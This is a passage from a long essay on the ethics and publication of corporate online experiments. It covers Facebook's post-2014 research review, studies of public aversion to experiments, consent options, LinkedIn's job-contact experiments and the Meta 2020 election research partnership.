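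Sifry suspected a political motive. Women, young people and city dwellers were more likely than others to use Facebook, so even a button shown to everyone probably sent more Obama supporters than Romney supporters to the polls, and Facebook would not want Republicans in Congress to dwell on that. An experiment that nudged independents to the left would have been even harder to explain to them. Another possible reason no article appeared is that journals might well have been reluctant to publish a survey with a 1% response rate.

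Buckley also told Sifry that Facebook would do no research with the voting button in the 2014 election. That might be an example of the "not at all" in the *Nature* warning. Sifry pointed out, however, that the public had only Facebook's word for it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has stopped experimenting or has only stopped disclosing its experiments.

Despite that uncertainty, the warning has come to be treated as something like a finding. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, a section of a textbook on social research, says the criticism "may have" driven this kind of research "into the shadows". The only source it cites for this is Meyer's 2014 writing, which was a forecast and could not have recorded what companies did afterwards.

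### Facebook's internal review

In October 2014 Facebook announced new rules for its research. Mike Schroepfer, the company's chief technology officer, wrote in *Research at Facebook* that it had been unprepared for the reaction to the emotional contagion paper. He said Facebook should have considered non-experimental ways to study the question, had more senior people review the study, and explained more clearly why and how it was done.

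The new rules covered internal work as well as research that Facebook might publish, so staff had no incentive to keep a project unpublished just to avoid review. Studies of particular groups, such as people of a certain age, studies of deeply personal subjects, such as emotions, and joint projects with academics would go through an enhanced review before they began. A panel of senior researchers, engineers, lawyers, and privacy and policy staff would conduct the reviews. Facebook also added research ethics to its training for new engineers and promised to collect its published papers on one website.

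Meyer responded the same day in *Facebook Announces New Research Policies*, which she called a rushed first reaction. She welcomed Facebook's decision to keep publishing at least some of its research. That decision was some evidence against her warning, though it left Facebook free to withhold the rest. She said nobody could judge the panel without knowing who sat on it, whether they had any training in research ethics, when they would waive consent, and whether a researcher could appeal a refusal. She noted that university boards make mistakes, approving some bad studies and blocking some good ones.

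Schroepfer's suggestion that Facebook should have used other methods alarmed Meyer most. Without an experiment, a researcher could compare people whose friends post cheerful things with people whose friends don't. But cheerful people may simply have cheerful friends, so the comparison would not show whether the posts had changed anyone's mood. Academics often settle for such methods because they lack access to a platform's systems. Meyer thought Facebook should judge a study by the risk it adds for users, whatever its method. If companies followed Schroepfer's suggestion, the outcry would have led to weaker published research rather than to secrecy or silence.

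Facebook gave more detail in June 2016, when Jackman (2016) described the process from the employee's side in *Research review at Facebook*. Employees who do research first take a course on the review programme. They then propose each project to a research lead, an expert in the relevant field who has training in research ethics. If the project is a routine product improvement, such as a test of the size or colour of a button, the lead can approve it quickly. If it concerns a particular group of people or a deeply personal subject, the lead sends it to a group of five reviewers. Leads can also send any other project to the group, and Jackman says they tend to do so when in doubt.

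The five reviewers weigh the likely benefits, such as a better service or a contribution to general knowledge, against the risks, including risks to privacy or vulnerable people. They often consult other experts, some from outside the company. Research begins only when the whole group agrees that the benefits to Facebook, its users and society are clear, and that it has dealt with the possible harms. Consumerist's *Facebook Now Has An Internal Panel Reviewing Research On You*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the reviewers consider whether users would expect the company to use their data this way. It also reports that Facebook had hired a former manager of Stanford's IRB to run the process, which partly answers Meyer's question about training.

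Jackman and a colleague, Lauri Kanerva, also described the process in a law review article, "Evolving the IRB". Their committee consisted of five Facebook employees, including experts in law, ethics, communications and policy, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*. A university's IRB must include at least one outsider, but everyone on Facebook's committee worked for the company, which stood to gain from the research. Advice from outside experts helps, but they had no vote. The inclusion of a communications expert also suggests that the committee considered the company's reputation as well as users' welfare. Protecting one often protects the other, but a study that harms people without their noticing poses little threat to a company's reputation.

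The second weakness is that a single research lead decided which projects the group would see. A company that runs thousands of tests needs some such filter, but this one depends on how an employee describes a project. A lead could have seen Messing's experiment as a study of political behaviour and sent it to the group, or seen it as just a test of whether people like more news in their feeds, which is close to how Buckley described it. Jackman's examples of deeply personal subjects include breakups and suicide prevention but not politics.

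Meyer saw no clear reason for the additional review of work with academics. It may have been meant to prevent a repeat of the emotional contagion study, in which neither Facebook nor Cornell had taken clear responsibility for the ethics. But outside academics usually want to publish, so the rule burdened the research that the public was most likely to hear about. A Facebook team working alone on a less sensitive subject could skip the extra review. Jackman does not list academic partners among the reasons for sending a project to the group, so Facebook may have dropped the rule by 2016 or may not have mentioned it.

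In the invented example, a good review process might lower the risk of a backlash from 5% to 3%. Publishing would then be worth 9, compared with 8 for withholding. But if the delay and paperwork from the extra review of joint projects reduced the value of publishing by more than 1, withholding would again be worth more.

The largest gap in Jackman's account is that it does not mention getting people's consent or telling them afterwards. Most of the anger in 2014 was about people not knowing that they were in an experiment, and Meyer had asked when Facebook would waive consent. The account also omits the number of projects the group had reviewed or turned down. The group would almost certainly have had to review the emotional contagion study, since emotions were Schroepfer's own example of a personal subject. It might have asked for changes, or it might have decided that the study had clear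 benefits and hardly any risk, as Yarkoni and many others believed. In that case, Facebook could have run the same experiment again without telling anyone and still followed its new rules.

### Calo's consumer subject review boards

A year before the outcry, the law professor Ryan Calo (2013) had already proposed an ethics board inside companies, as a thought experiment, in *Consumer Subject Review Boards*. Calo was less worried about the research itself than about what companies could do with the results. Companies know far more about their customers than customers know about them, and they control the websites and shops where the two meet. Some banks, for example, had used software to process customers' transactions in whatever order produced the most overdraft fees. Calo imagined a company that learns from data when a person on a diet is least able to resist junk food, and advertises to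 her at that moment.

Such a company doesn't need a review board's approval, but Calo didn't think university rules would suit businesses, which have to work quickly and protect trade secrets. He proposed instead that a government agency or the industry itself commission a report on the ethics of consumer research, like the Belmont Report, and officially publish its principles. Every company that studied consumers on a large scale would then set up a small committee of employees from different fields, such as law and engineering, to review projects under rules fixed in advance.

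Calo's committee resembles the review process Facebook later built, and it has the same weakness, since its reviewers would also be employees. Calo admitted that companies would find many ways to game the system. But his committee would consider who benefited from a project, while Facebook's process looked mainly at whether its subject was sensitive. Calo's committee would quickly approve a project clearly meant to benefit consumers and look harder at a study of how long cinema audiences will sit through advertisements before they demand a refund. Under Facebook's rules, a test of how many advertisements users will tolerate could pass as routine product work, because it isn't about any particular group or anything deeply personal.

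The other difference is that Facebook wrote its own criteria. Under Calo's plan, outsiders would have helped write one published set of principles for all companies. He hoped companies would accept this because a board could catch a scandal before it happened. If the boards were strict and open enough, regulators might also give companies that used them some protection from legal action. After the outcry, Calo wrote in an email that Facebook "would have fared better" with such a board, because it would have had established criteria and a record of when and why it approved the study. Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy* reproduces the email from a press article. Such a record would have helped Cornell, the journal and Facebook answer questions they struggled with in 2014. But it would help the public only if the company released it, and Calo did not propose that companies publish their boards'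 decisions.

Jules Polonetsky, Omer Tene and Joseph Jerome developed Calo's idea of review boards further in a 2015 paper on ethical review outside universities. Future of Privacy Forum's *Beyond the Common Rule* introduces the paper. Facebook's own review process is harder to trace after 2016. Jackman wrote that the company had designed it to be flexible and expected to keep changing it, and it is unclear how much of it Meta still uses.

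## 2015 to 2020: what people object to and what consent could mean

Facebook's internal reviewers had to guess which experiments would upset people, and they judged mostly by subject matter. Between 2015 and 2020, two teams of researchers tested what people object to and reached opposite conclusions. One team found that many people object to an experiment even when they would accept everything it tests. The other found that people object only to bad treatment, and mind it a little less when it is part of an experiment.

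The disagreement matters for the warning about secrecy. If people dislike experiments in general, a company risks a scandal whenever it publishes one. If they dislike only bad treatment, the company can safely publish most of its tests and will mainly hide the ones that deserve criticism.

### The A/B illusion

*Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, a 2015 law review article by Meyer, pointed out that companies, hospitals and governments constantly introduce untested changes, and that no regulator could demand evidence for all of them. An organisation that tries a change on half of its users at least finds out whether it works, yet people find this more suspicious than giving the untested change to everyone. Meyer called this reaction the "A/B illusion" and considered it a moral mistake. In a New York Times op-ed with the psychologist Christopher Chabris, Meyer (2015) argued that experimenting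 on people without their consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing one option on everyone by intuition.

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, give the example of the education company Pearson, which randomly assigned schools one of three versions of its maths and computing software. Two versions showed students encouraging messages as they worked, and the third showed none. When the press reported the test in 2018, people condemned it. As far as Meyer and colleagues knew, nobody had complained earlier, when all students used software without encouragement, and hardly anyone would have complained if Pearson had encouraged everyone. The students who saw no messages attempted more problems, so a company that trusted its instincts might have made the software worse.

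### The checklist experiments

Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 people to see whether this reaction was common. In the first, 413 online workers read about a hospital director who wants to reduce deadly catheter infections and thinks a checklist of safety steps might help. Some read that the director had the checklist printed on the back of doctors' ID badges, and others read that it was put on posters in the treatment rooms. The rest read that the director ran an experiment, randomly assigning patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster. Each person rated the decision they had read about from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

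The badge scored 3.93 on average, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. The experiment was 0.94 standard deviations (*d*) below the badge and 1.32 below the poster. By convention, a gap of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Three repeats, with 386, 343 and 679 people, found smaller gaps in the same direction. Some participants learned that after a year all patients would get whichever method had saved more lives, but this made almost no difference to their ratings.

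The descriptions did not mention consent. In the four studies whose comments the team analysed, 18% of the people who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the patients, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy for everyone. This is inconsistent, because in every version the patients get a badge or a poster without agreeing to it. Another 24% of those who read about an experiment objected to the experimenting itself, for example to treating people as "guinea pigs", compared with one of the 791 people who read about a policy.

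The gap may exist because people prefer the badge or the poster and don't want half the patients to miss out. To test this, the team described a doctor who prescribes either "drug A" or "drug B" for high blood pressure, which gives readers no reason to prefer one. The gap was still 0.96. It shrank to 0.64 when the story took place in a walk-in clinic where different doctors already prescribed different drugs and patients saw whichever doctor was free. When the team repeated the clinic study with a different survey company, the gap was only 0.15, which could be due to chance.

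Education and scientific knowledge hardly affected the ratings. Health workers at Geisinger, the health system where Meyer worked, disliked the experiments about as much as the public did, with gaps of 0.86 for the checklist and 0.87 for the drugs. In an earlier survey there, 98% of respondents agreed that a health system needs to learn from its own practice.

In the comments the team analysed, about one person in ten said that experts already know, or should know, what works. That belief is wrong in the stories, but it isn't foolish in general. A director who runs an experiment admits to not knowing which posters work, whereas picking them without a test suggests there is a reason for the choice. The wording may also have mattered, since only the descriptions of the tests used the word "experiment".

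### The opposing result

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020), in *Critical condition*, came to the opposite conclusion after six studies in which people judged either a company's policy change or an experiment testing it. When people accepted all the policies, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and a lack of consent. When they rejected one of the policies, they rejected the experiment too, but less strongly than the policy. In an Esade interview, *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Uri Simonsohn gives the example of an employer who wants staff to go to the gym. People accept a test of paying them to go, but object to a test of fining them if they don't, because they dislike the fine itself.

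The two teams disagreed partly about how to compare an experiment with the policies it tests. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, imagine randomly giving each person a dessert that contains either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30% of people, but a random choice between them is unacceptable to 60%. Meyer and colleagues had compared the experiment with each policy separately, which would make the dessert experiment look unpopular even though none of these people objects to experiments.

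The published figures for seven of Meyer and colleagues' scenarios fit this criticism well. The table shows the percentage of people who rated each option inappropriate. The last column shows the percentage who would object to at least one policy if objections to A and B were unrelated. In the retirement plan scenario, for example, 81% accepted each policy, so about 65% would accept both and 35% would reject at least one.

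| Scenario | Policy A | Policy B | Experiment | At least one policy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 16 | 9 | 21 | 23 |
| Self-driving cars | 12 | 19 | 28 | 28 |
| Retirement plans | 19 | 19 | 37 | 35 |
| Recruiting health workers | 9 | 10 | 17 | 18 |
| Reducing poverty | 24 | 11 | 35 | 32 |
| Teachers' well-being | 12 | 28 | 32 | 37 |
| Basic income | 21 | 19 | 22 | 36 |

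The last two columns are close in every row except basic income, where the experiment was much more popular than calculated. The calculated figures are a little too high, because someone who dislikes one policy is somewhat more likely to dislike the other. Dietvorst and colleagues measured this correlation in a new sample and adjusted for it. The experiments then scored 3.48 on average and people's less preferred policy scored 3.44, so there was no sign of a special dislike of experiments.

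This doesn't explain the results for the checklist and the drugs, which Dietvorst and colleagues did not reanalyse. They thought those stories had a different flaw, because people were reacting to what the experiment revealed about the director or the doctor. A director who compares badges with posters has thought of two ways to save lives and is withholding one from each patient, when doctors could easily have both. In the drug story, only the doctor who runs an experiment seems unsure how to treat patients, and that doctor may be breaking the law by running a trial without oversight.

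### People who saw all the options

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) showed each of 1,955 people both policies and the experiment. They used five scenarios, including three that the opposing team had preferred. In four of them, people rated the experiment 0.24 to 0.39 standard deviations below their own less preferred policy. In the fifth, about self-driving cars, they rated it 0.25 standard deviations higher.

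Overall, 24% of participants called the experiment inappropriate even though they did not object to either policy. The dessert example cannot explain their answers. But participants were divided, with 37% ranking the experiment best of the three options and 44% ranking it worst. In the clinic scenario, 59% ranked the experiment best, although its average rating was still the lowest.

The choice of scenario probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. Meyer and colleagues mostly asked about medicine and public policy, and none of their nine topics was a social network or a search engine. Mislavsky and colleagues asked about companies, often with little at stake. People may expect a doctor to know the right treatment but not a shop to know the best website layout. The format also mattered. In a real controversy, people usually hear only about the experiment. When participants saw all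 the options together, the gap between the experiment and the average policy was wider for genetic testing and retirement plans but much narrower for self-driving cars.

Later replications have not settled the matter. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) reports seven studies with 5,200 people. The one that copied an original study exactly found the same dislike of experiments. The other six varied the wording, countries and recruitment sites, and taken together they did not support a general aversion. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* presented this as a refutation. But *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) pointed out that those six studies had changed many things at once. For instance, participants rated several hospitals on six questions each, while the original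 participants rated one doctor on one question. It is unclear which change removed the effect, or whether people just got tired of answering.

Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 57% rated the experiment below both of the policies it compared, and between 6% and 35% rated it above both. The public was clearly averse to an experiment on mask rules, with a gap of 0.56, but showed no clear aversion to trials of Covid drugs and vaccines. This fits the idea that people dislike experiments when they think an expert should already have the answer, since it was widely known that nobody yet had a proven treatment for the new disease.

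People may also be less hostile to experiments than their moral ratings suggest. *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025) used a German scheme that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators. Only 39% of people thought an experiment comparing two ways to promote the scheme was the most moral option, but 61% said they would choose it. When 500 other people made a choice that could actually be applied to 200 households, 72% chose the experiment, as did 67% of 75 officials and charity staff. However, the participants were deciding for other people and could later earn money by predicting the results, which puts them closer to the position of a company running an experiment than to that of its users.

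On balance, the original claim that people generally dislike harmless experiments was too broad, but a sizeable minority in many of these studies did dislike them. A minority can be enough to cause a scandal, because even 1% of a platform's billion users is ten million people.

### When the argument works

Meyer's argument is strongest for tests like Pearson's, where few people would mind either version and nobody knows which is better. It is weaker when one version would be unacceptable as a policy for everyone. OkCupid could hardly have defended telling all its badly matched users they were ideal partners. Dietvorst and colleagues think this explains the famous scandals, and Simonsohn says users would have objected even more if Facebook had given everyone a sadder feed. The argument is also weaker when experts expect one version to do harm but don't know which, as in the emotional contagion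 study.

The comparison with ordinary policies also leaves out how people find out about them. In the surveys, everyone learned about the policy they were judging, but a real platform can change its feed for everybody without announcing it. Many people didn't know before 2014 that Facebook filtered their feeds, so they had never accepted the filtering. Some of what looks like a dislike of experiments may come from experiments leading to papers more often than untested changes do. That gives a company a reason to withhold a paper even if its users judge experiments and untested changes by the same standard.

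The argument also assumes that whoever runs the test wants the version that is better for the people in it. The hospital director measures survival and will adopt whatever saves more lives, but a company may measure profit. In a 2018 plan for one of their studies, Mislavsky and colleagues described Amazon comparing recommendations of the highest-rated products with recommendations of the most profitable ones, and labelled the profitable option "Bad". When one of two versions earns more by serving users worse, a company choosing blindly will pick it about half the time, while a company that runs a good test and goes by profit will pick it nearly every time. The casino chain that found gamblers did not notice worse odds is an example. For such a company, a test on half its users can eventually do more damage than an untested change for all of them.

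Simonsohn advises companies to test only policies that users would accept outside an experiment, to survey users if in doubt, and not to be afraid to tell them about the tests. This advice would prevent some scandals, but a survey can only cover the harms its designers think to ask about. Simonsohn also says that after the Facebook outcry, several companies, not named in the interview, stopped working with academics who ran experiments. The *Nature* column had warned of this.

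### What each form of consent would do

Companies could also ask people for consent, or at least tell them about experiments. They usually rely on the terms of use for this, which costs nothing and keeps all users in the sample. A general clause about research mainly protects the company, since it does not tell users what will happen to them. It also did not protect Facebook from controversy when it published its experiment in 2014.

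Outside researchers can still publish experiments run without participants' consent if a review board agrees. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* (2024) reports a test on Meta's advertising system of messages encouraging people in six countries to get vaccinated against Covid-19. The University of Texas at Austin's review board did not require consent, because Meta gave the researchers only totals and no data on individuals. This protects people's privacy, but a message can still influence people the researchers cannot identify.

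A company could instead let people opt out, either by sending a notice before each test or by telling users once that it runs tests and offering a permanent off switch. The permanent switch is less likely to spoil the results, because people don't know which test they are in. If 5% of users opt out, and the change would have affected them three times as much as everyone else, the test will underestimate the average effect by about a tenth. That error is tolerable for most purposes, but it is more worrying if those 5% include most of the people the change would seriously harm, because the company might then decide the change was safe and introduce it for everyone.

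Medical research suggests that notice may matter more to people than being asked for permission. *Willingness to participate in pragmatic dialysis trials* describes a survey of 200 dialysis patients about a hypothetical trial of blood pressure treatment. 84% were willing for their clinic to take part if it asked each patient to opt in, 82% if patients could opt out, 81% if the clinic only notified them, and 66% if it told them nothing. Notice alone therefore raised willingness by 15 percentage points, and asking for permission added only three more. Patients probably trust their clinic more than users trust a social network, so the figures may not apply to online experiments. But if something similar holds online, a company could make it noticeably safer to publish its experiments just by telling users about them.

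A standing panel of volunteers would give people a more genuine choice. Members would agree once to take part in certain kinds of experiments, perhaps for payment. The company could exclude children, check on members' welfare and let them leave at any time. It could also publish the results fairly safely, because no participant could claim not to have known about the experiments.

The drawback of a volunteer panel is its sample. Meyer and colleagues note that people who volunteer for experiments tend to like research and may respond differently from everyone else. A panel would also be small. With 10,000 people in each group, the smallest detectable effect would be about 1.6 percentage points by the rule of thumb from the comment box example, or eight times the effect of the larger box. And a panel would be poorly suited to studying how influence spreads between friends, since most members'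 friends would not have volunteered. This matters because most of the extra votes that researchers credited to Facebook's 2010 election message came through friends.

Asking users to consent to each study protects them most, provided they understand what they are agreeing to, and comes closest to what journals normally expect. But only 1% of the users whom Facebook invited to its 2012 election survey responded. At that rate, Facebook would have to ask 128 million users to get the 1.28 million that the comment box test needs. The rate might be much higher for consent, because a single click is easier than a survey, but those who agreed would still differ from those who ignored the request. A Covid vaccination trial described in *Practice Facilitation to Support Primary Care Physicians With COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake* (2025) received a waiver of consent for this reason. The researchers let people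 opt out and offered a debriefing at the end.

Asking for consent can also reveal what a study is about. Some medical researchers avoid this by assigning people to groups first and asking for consent afterwards. *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* found that most people accepted such designs, though they were less comfortable with them in emotionally charged situations. The hypothetical trial they considered was a low-stakes one, testing a common food supplement. For online tests that deal with sensitive topics or deceive people, *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* (2022) suggests moving the study from the social media platform to a website the researchers control, where they can obtain consent or debrief people. The researchers then no longer see how people behave in their normal feeds.

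Vogt and colleagues report that in a separate study, people disliked experiments less when told that the participants had agreed to take part, but some dislike remained.

Debriefing means telling people after the experiment what the company did and why. It comes too late to give them a choice about taking part, but it can correct false information, as OkCupid did with its match scores, and tell anyone who had a bad experience where to get help. It doesn't affect the sample unless people are allowed to withdraw their data. A company could combine it with any of the other methods. For a harmless test, it needs little more than a message with a link.

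It is less clear that debriefing makes publication safer. In 2025, researchers disclosed that they had tested AI-written messages on Reddit users, and the disclosure started the scandal. People who learn afterwards that someone deceived them may well be angrier than people who never find out. But debriefing does reduce the incentive to keep results secret. In the invented mood experiment, the company benefited from withholding the results only because exposure was unlikely. A company that has told every participant about the experiment has already exposed it, so it would gain little by withholding the paper. It would instead have to decide whether to run an experiment that it must explain to the participants.

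## 2015 to 2026: what platforms went on publishing

Facebook kept publishing research after the outcry. In October 2014, the month it announced its new research rules, three of its data scientists, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, submitted a paper on politics in the News Feed to *Science*, which published it the following May. Messing had already worked on the subject in the 2012 news experiment, which Adamic had described on stage. *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* examines whether the site traps people in a "filter bubble" of views they already hold.

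"Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook" (2015) covered 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles, over six months beginning on 7 July 2014, days after the outcry over Facebook's emotional contagion experiment. Users could miss news from the other political side because their friends didn't share it, Facebook's ranking pushed it down, or they didn't click on it.

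| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing share of news, if random users supplied it | 45% | 40% |
| Opposing share of the news that friends posted | 24% | 35% |
| Reduction due to Facebook's ranking | 8% | 5% |
| Reduction due to people's own clicks | 6% | 17% |

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's choices did more than the algorithm to limit what they saw. Facebook (2015) publicised the paper on its own site the day it came out.

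The critics mostly objected to the interpretation. Nathan Jurgenson, a social theorist who worked for Snapchat, pointed out in The Society Pages that among liberals, the algorithm had a larger effect than clicking. The sample was also unusual, because only 9% of users stated their politics. That figure appeared only in the supplementary material. Jurgenson thought Facebook was playing down its part in what people see. He quoted the online version as having "conclusively" established the result for Facebook in general, while the version printed in June limits it to "the population under study". The criticism may have led to that change, but it did not stop the paper or become a scandal.

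Bakshy and colleagues called their study observational, and it had passed Facebook's new ethics review. It used the kind of method that Schroepfer had recommended and Meyer had worried about. It could show how much opposing news reached people, but not whether that news changed anyone's mind. The paper is therefore good evidence against the prediction that companies would stop publishing, but weaker evidence against the prediction that they would give up on experiments.

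The 2012 voting study is a better test because it was both experimental and politically sensitive. Facebook put a banner about voting at the top of users' feeds and showed them posts about friends who had voted. Of some 254 million eligible users, 96% were assigned both the banner and the posts, 1% neither, and the rest only one. Jones and colleagues, who included Facebook staff, matched about 15 million of these users to voting records in 13 states. Turnout was 0.24 percentage points higher among those assigned both than among those assigned neither, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.44. The team estimated that the messages produced 270,000 extra votes, two-thirds of them through friends.

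That paper came out in April 2017, almost four and a half years after the election, whereas the paper on the 2010 experiment had taken less than two. The delay could be due to fear of another outcry or to the difficulty of placing a replication, which leading journals value less than a first discovery. AAAS's *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015), the abstract of a conference talk, had already made the result public eight months after the outcry. The published paper caused no scandal comparable to that of 2014.

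### LinkedIn's experiments with job contacts

In September 2022, *Science* published a set of experiments by LinkedIn, the professional network owned by Microsoft. The people in them had more at stake than the Facebook users who were shown gloomier posts for a week. In 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly varied the new contacts it suggested to more than 20 million members through its People You May Know feature. Some versions led members to form more "weak ties", meaning connections to people they barely knew, and others led them to form fewer.

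Sociologists have argued since the 1970s that weak ties are especially useful for finding work, because close friends tend to know about the same jobs. The experiments largely confirmed this. According to a New York Times report reprinted in the NZ Herald, people who received more suggestions of moderately weak ties were twice as likely to get jobs at those contacts' companies as people who received more suggestions of strong ties. The most useful new contacts shared about ten connections with the member.

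LinkedIn had not told members that they were in an experiment. The bioethicist Craig Klugman objected in the Hastings Center's *Clicking 'Accept' Is Not Informed Consent* that members had neither agreed to take part nor been debriefed. He wrote that they would have had to read 46 pages of terms to learn that the company could experiment on them. The Times, however, found that the terms did not plainly say that LinkedIn might experiment on members. They said that it might use personal data for research, and they barred outside researchers from experimenting on members.

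The company answered that it had followed its user agreement and had worked "without any experimentation on members", although the study reported millions of "experimental subjects". Karthik Rajkumar, a researcher at the company, said that the study had put nobody at a disadvantage in finding a job. This is hard to reconcile with the results, because if some suggestions lead to more jobs than others, people who got the less useful ones did worse than they might have, even if nobody knew beforehand which those were.

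Sinan Aral, the MIT professor who led the academic side, gave the better defence. His argument, which is close to Meyer's, is that a company that tests its algorithm on some members can then give everyone the better version. LinkedIn used the findings in other features, but when the Times asked, it had not changed People You May Know as a result of the study.

Eight years after the emotional contagion paper, a large company published a hidden experiment on people's careers in a leading journal, with academic co-authors. MIT's review board had approved the study. The objections closely resembled those of 2014, but they came mainly from ethicists and caused no comparable outcry. Experiments on jobs may upset people less than experiments on moods, or users may have become used to such tests.

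The paper's origin also shows how a company can publish with little risk. LinkedIn designed the tests as routine product work, and researchers there and at MIT thought of using them to test the theory of weak ties only after the first wave. A company that works in this order can see an experiment's results before deciding whether to involve academics. There is no evidence that LinkedIn chose its experiments for their flattering results, but readers of such a paper cannot tell how many other experiments went unpublished.

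### The studies of the 2020 election

The largest exception to the predicted silence began in 2020, when Facebook agreed to let academics study its effects on the US presidential election and publish whatever they found. Gary King and Nate Persily, founders of the data-sharing programme Social Science One, recommended Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker to lead the academics, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Stroud and Tucker assembled a team of 17. Facebook paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company, which Tucker told the journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) was "crucial to our independence".

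*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes how academics and Meta, as Facebook renamed itself in 2021, divided control of the study. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and they registered their plans publicly before they had any data. Meta could not block a result, but it kept the raw data on individuals, so its own researchers had to run the analyses. It could also refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds.

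The experiments addressed most of the complaints made in 2014. Facebook placed survey invitations at the top of people's feeds, and only those who gave informed consent took part. An outside review board approved the project. Participants could leave at any time and could withdraw their data until February 2023, when the researchers removed identifying details. The researchers agreed to stop early if the experiment affected participants' welfare much more than expected. Nyhan and colleagues chose to show people less content from politically like-minded sources rather than more, because showing more might have done harm.

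For three months, Facebook cut the share of like-minded content from 54% to 36% in the feeds of about half of 23,377 participants. This had no measurable effect on eight political attitudes, including hostility towards the other party. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, but not effects as small as those in the emotional contagion study, which were about 0.02. One drawback of asking people for consent first is a smaller sample.

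Consent covered only the experiment, but the same paper also used data on all active adult users to describe what Americans see on Facebook. Facebook estimated these users' politics with its own software. Jurgenson had suggested in 2015 that the company avoided publishing such estimates because they would look sinister, but they were published in *Nature* in 2023.

The project also included a deactivation study, in which some people stopped using Facebook or Instagram for several weeks before the election. Its effects on polarisation were close to zero. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes the study's most striking result as a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left Facebook. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 1.5% of the time, which is below the usual 5% limit for significance.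 But a study that measures many outcomes will turn up some such differences by luck. After the team corrected for this, that probability rose to 7.6%, and the paper reporting the study treated the effect as not significant.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Facebook's earlier papers used looser standards when they reported benefits, such as higher turnout. They argue that the same result would have shown that Facebook changes votes if it had been judged by those standards. The correction was reasonable, and nobody hid anything, since the paper printed both figures. But a result that narrowly misses a threshold is not evidence that Facebook had no effect on the vote.

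Researchers can do some of this work without a platform's help, because participants can deactivate their own accounts. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes a deactivation study during the 2022 French presidential election and combines its results with those of earlier studies. On average, deactivating Facebook raised people's well-being by 0.05 standard deviations. Meta had also studied the effect on well-being in an internal deactivation study called Project Mercury, which it did not publish.

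### How independent the election studies were

The academics had invited an observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, who sat in on about 350 online meetings. He found the research rigorous and trustworthy, but told Hendrix that it should not be a model for others because the academics had "independence by permission" (*Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, 2023).

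Most of Wagner's reasons concerned what happened before there were any results to publish. Meta let the academics switch off or replace existing features, for instance by showing posts in chronological order, but did not let them invent new ones that might reduce polarisation. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, since another team in the project had some. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. However, Columbia Journalism Review reports that Wagner and several of the academics believed Meta had supplied virtually all the data the academics requested and had not tried to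 influence the research.

Meta also guided the order of the papers. The project planned 17 and published the first four in July 2023. Meta's researchers had recommended starting with experiments on the platform, which they told Wagner were the least likely to show large effects. These were also the quickest to analyse, which was an innocent reason to start with them, but the first headlines were still about how little Facebook mattered.

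Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, encouraged that reading. He wrote that the studies added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation, as Tech Policy Press reported. Wagner replied that no serious researcher had claimed these features were the only cause. Some of the academics and officials at *Science* also thought Meta was overstating the findings, according to Columbia Journalism Review. *Science* had given its printed package the headline "Wired to Split" and refused Meta's request to add a question mark. Meta stressed in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside researchers had full independence and did not answer to the company.

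Bak-Coleman and colleagues also report in their 2025 paper that Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the election, which the published studies had not disclosed. They compare this to fitting air filters in a factory only while somebody measures its pollution. Because Facebook assigned participants at random, the measures did not necessarily make the comparisons between groups unfair. But the "normal" feed in the experiments contained less harmful content than usual, so the results apply less well to Facebook at other times.

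On balance, the project is strong evidence that a company will sometimes commit to publishing influence research on a sensitive subject before it knows the results, and then publish it. The academics could publish every result they obtained, but they could not study every question they wanted to. A company that controls what researchers study has less need to suppress their findings.

### Industry ties in leading journals

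Showing what happened to the field as a whole requires a count across many papers. The best attempt is *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), which covers 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. The articles have 1,210 authors in total.

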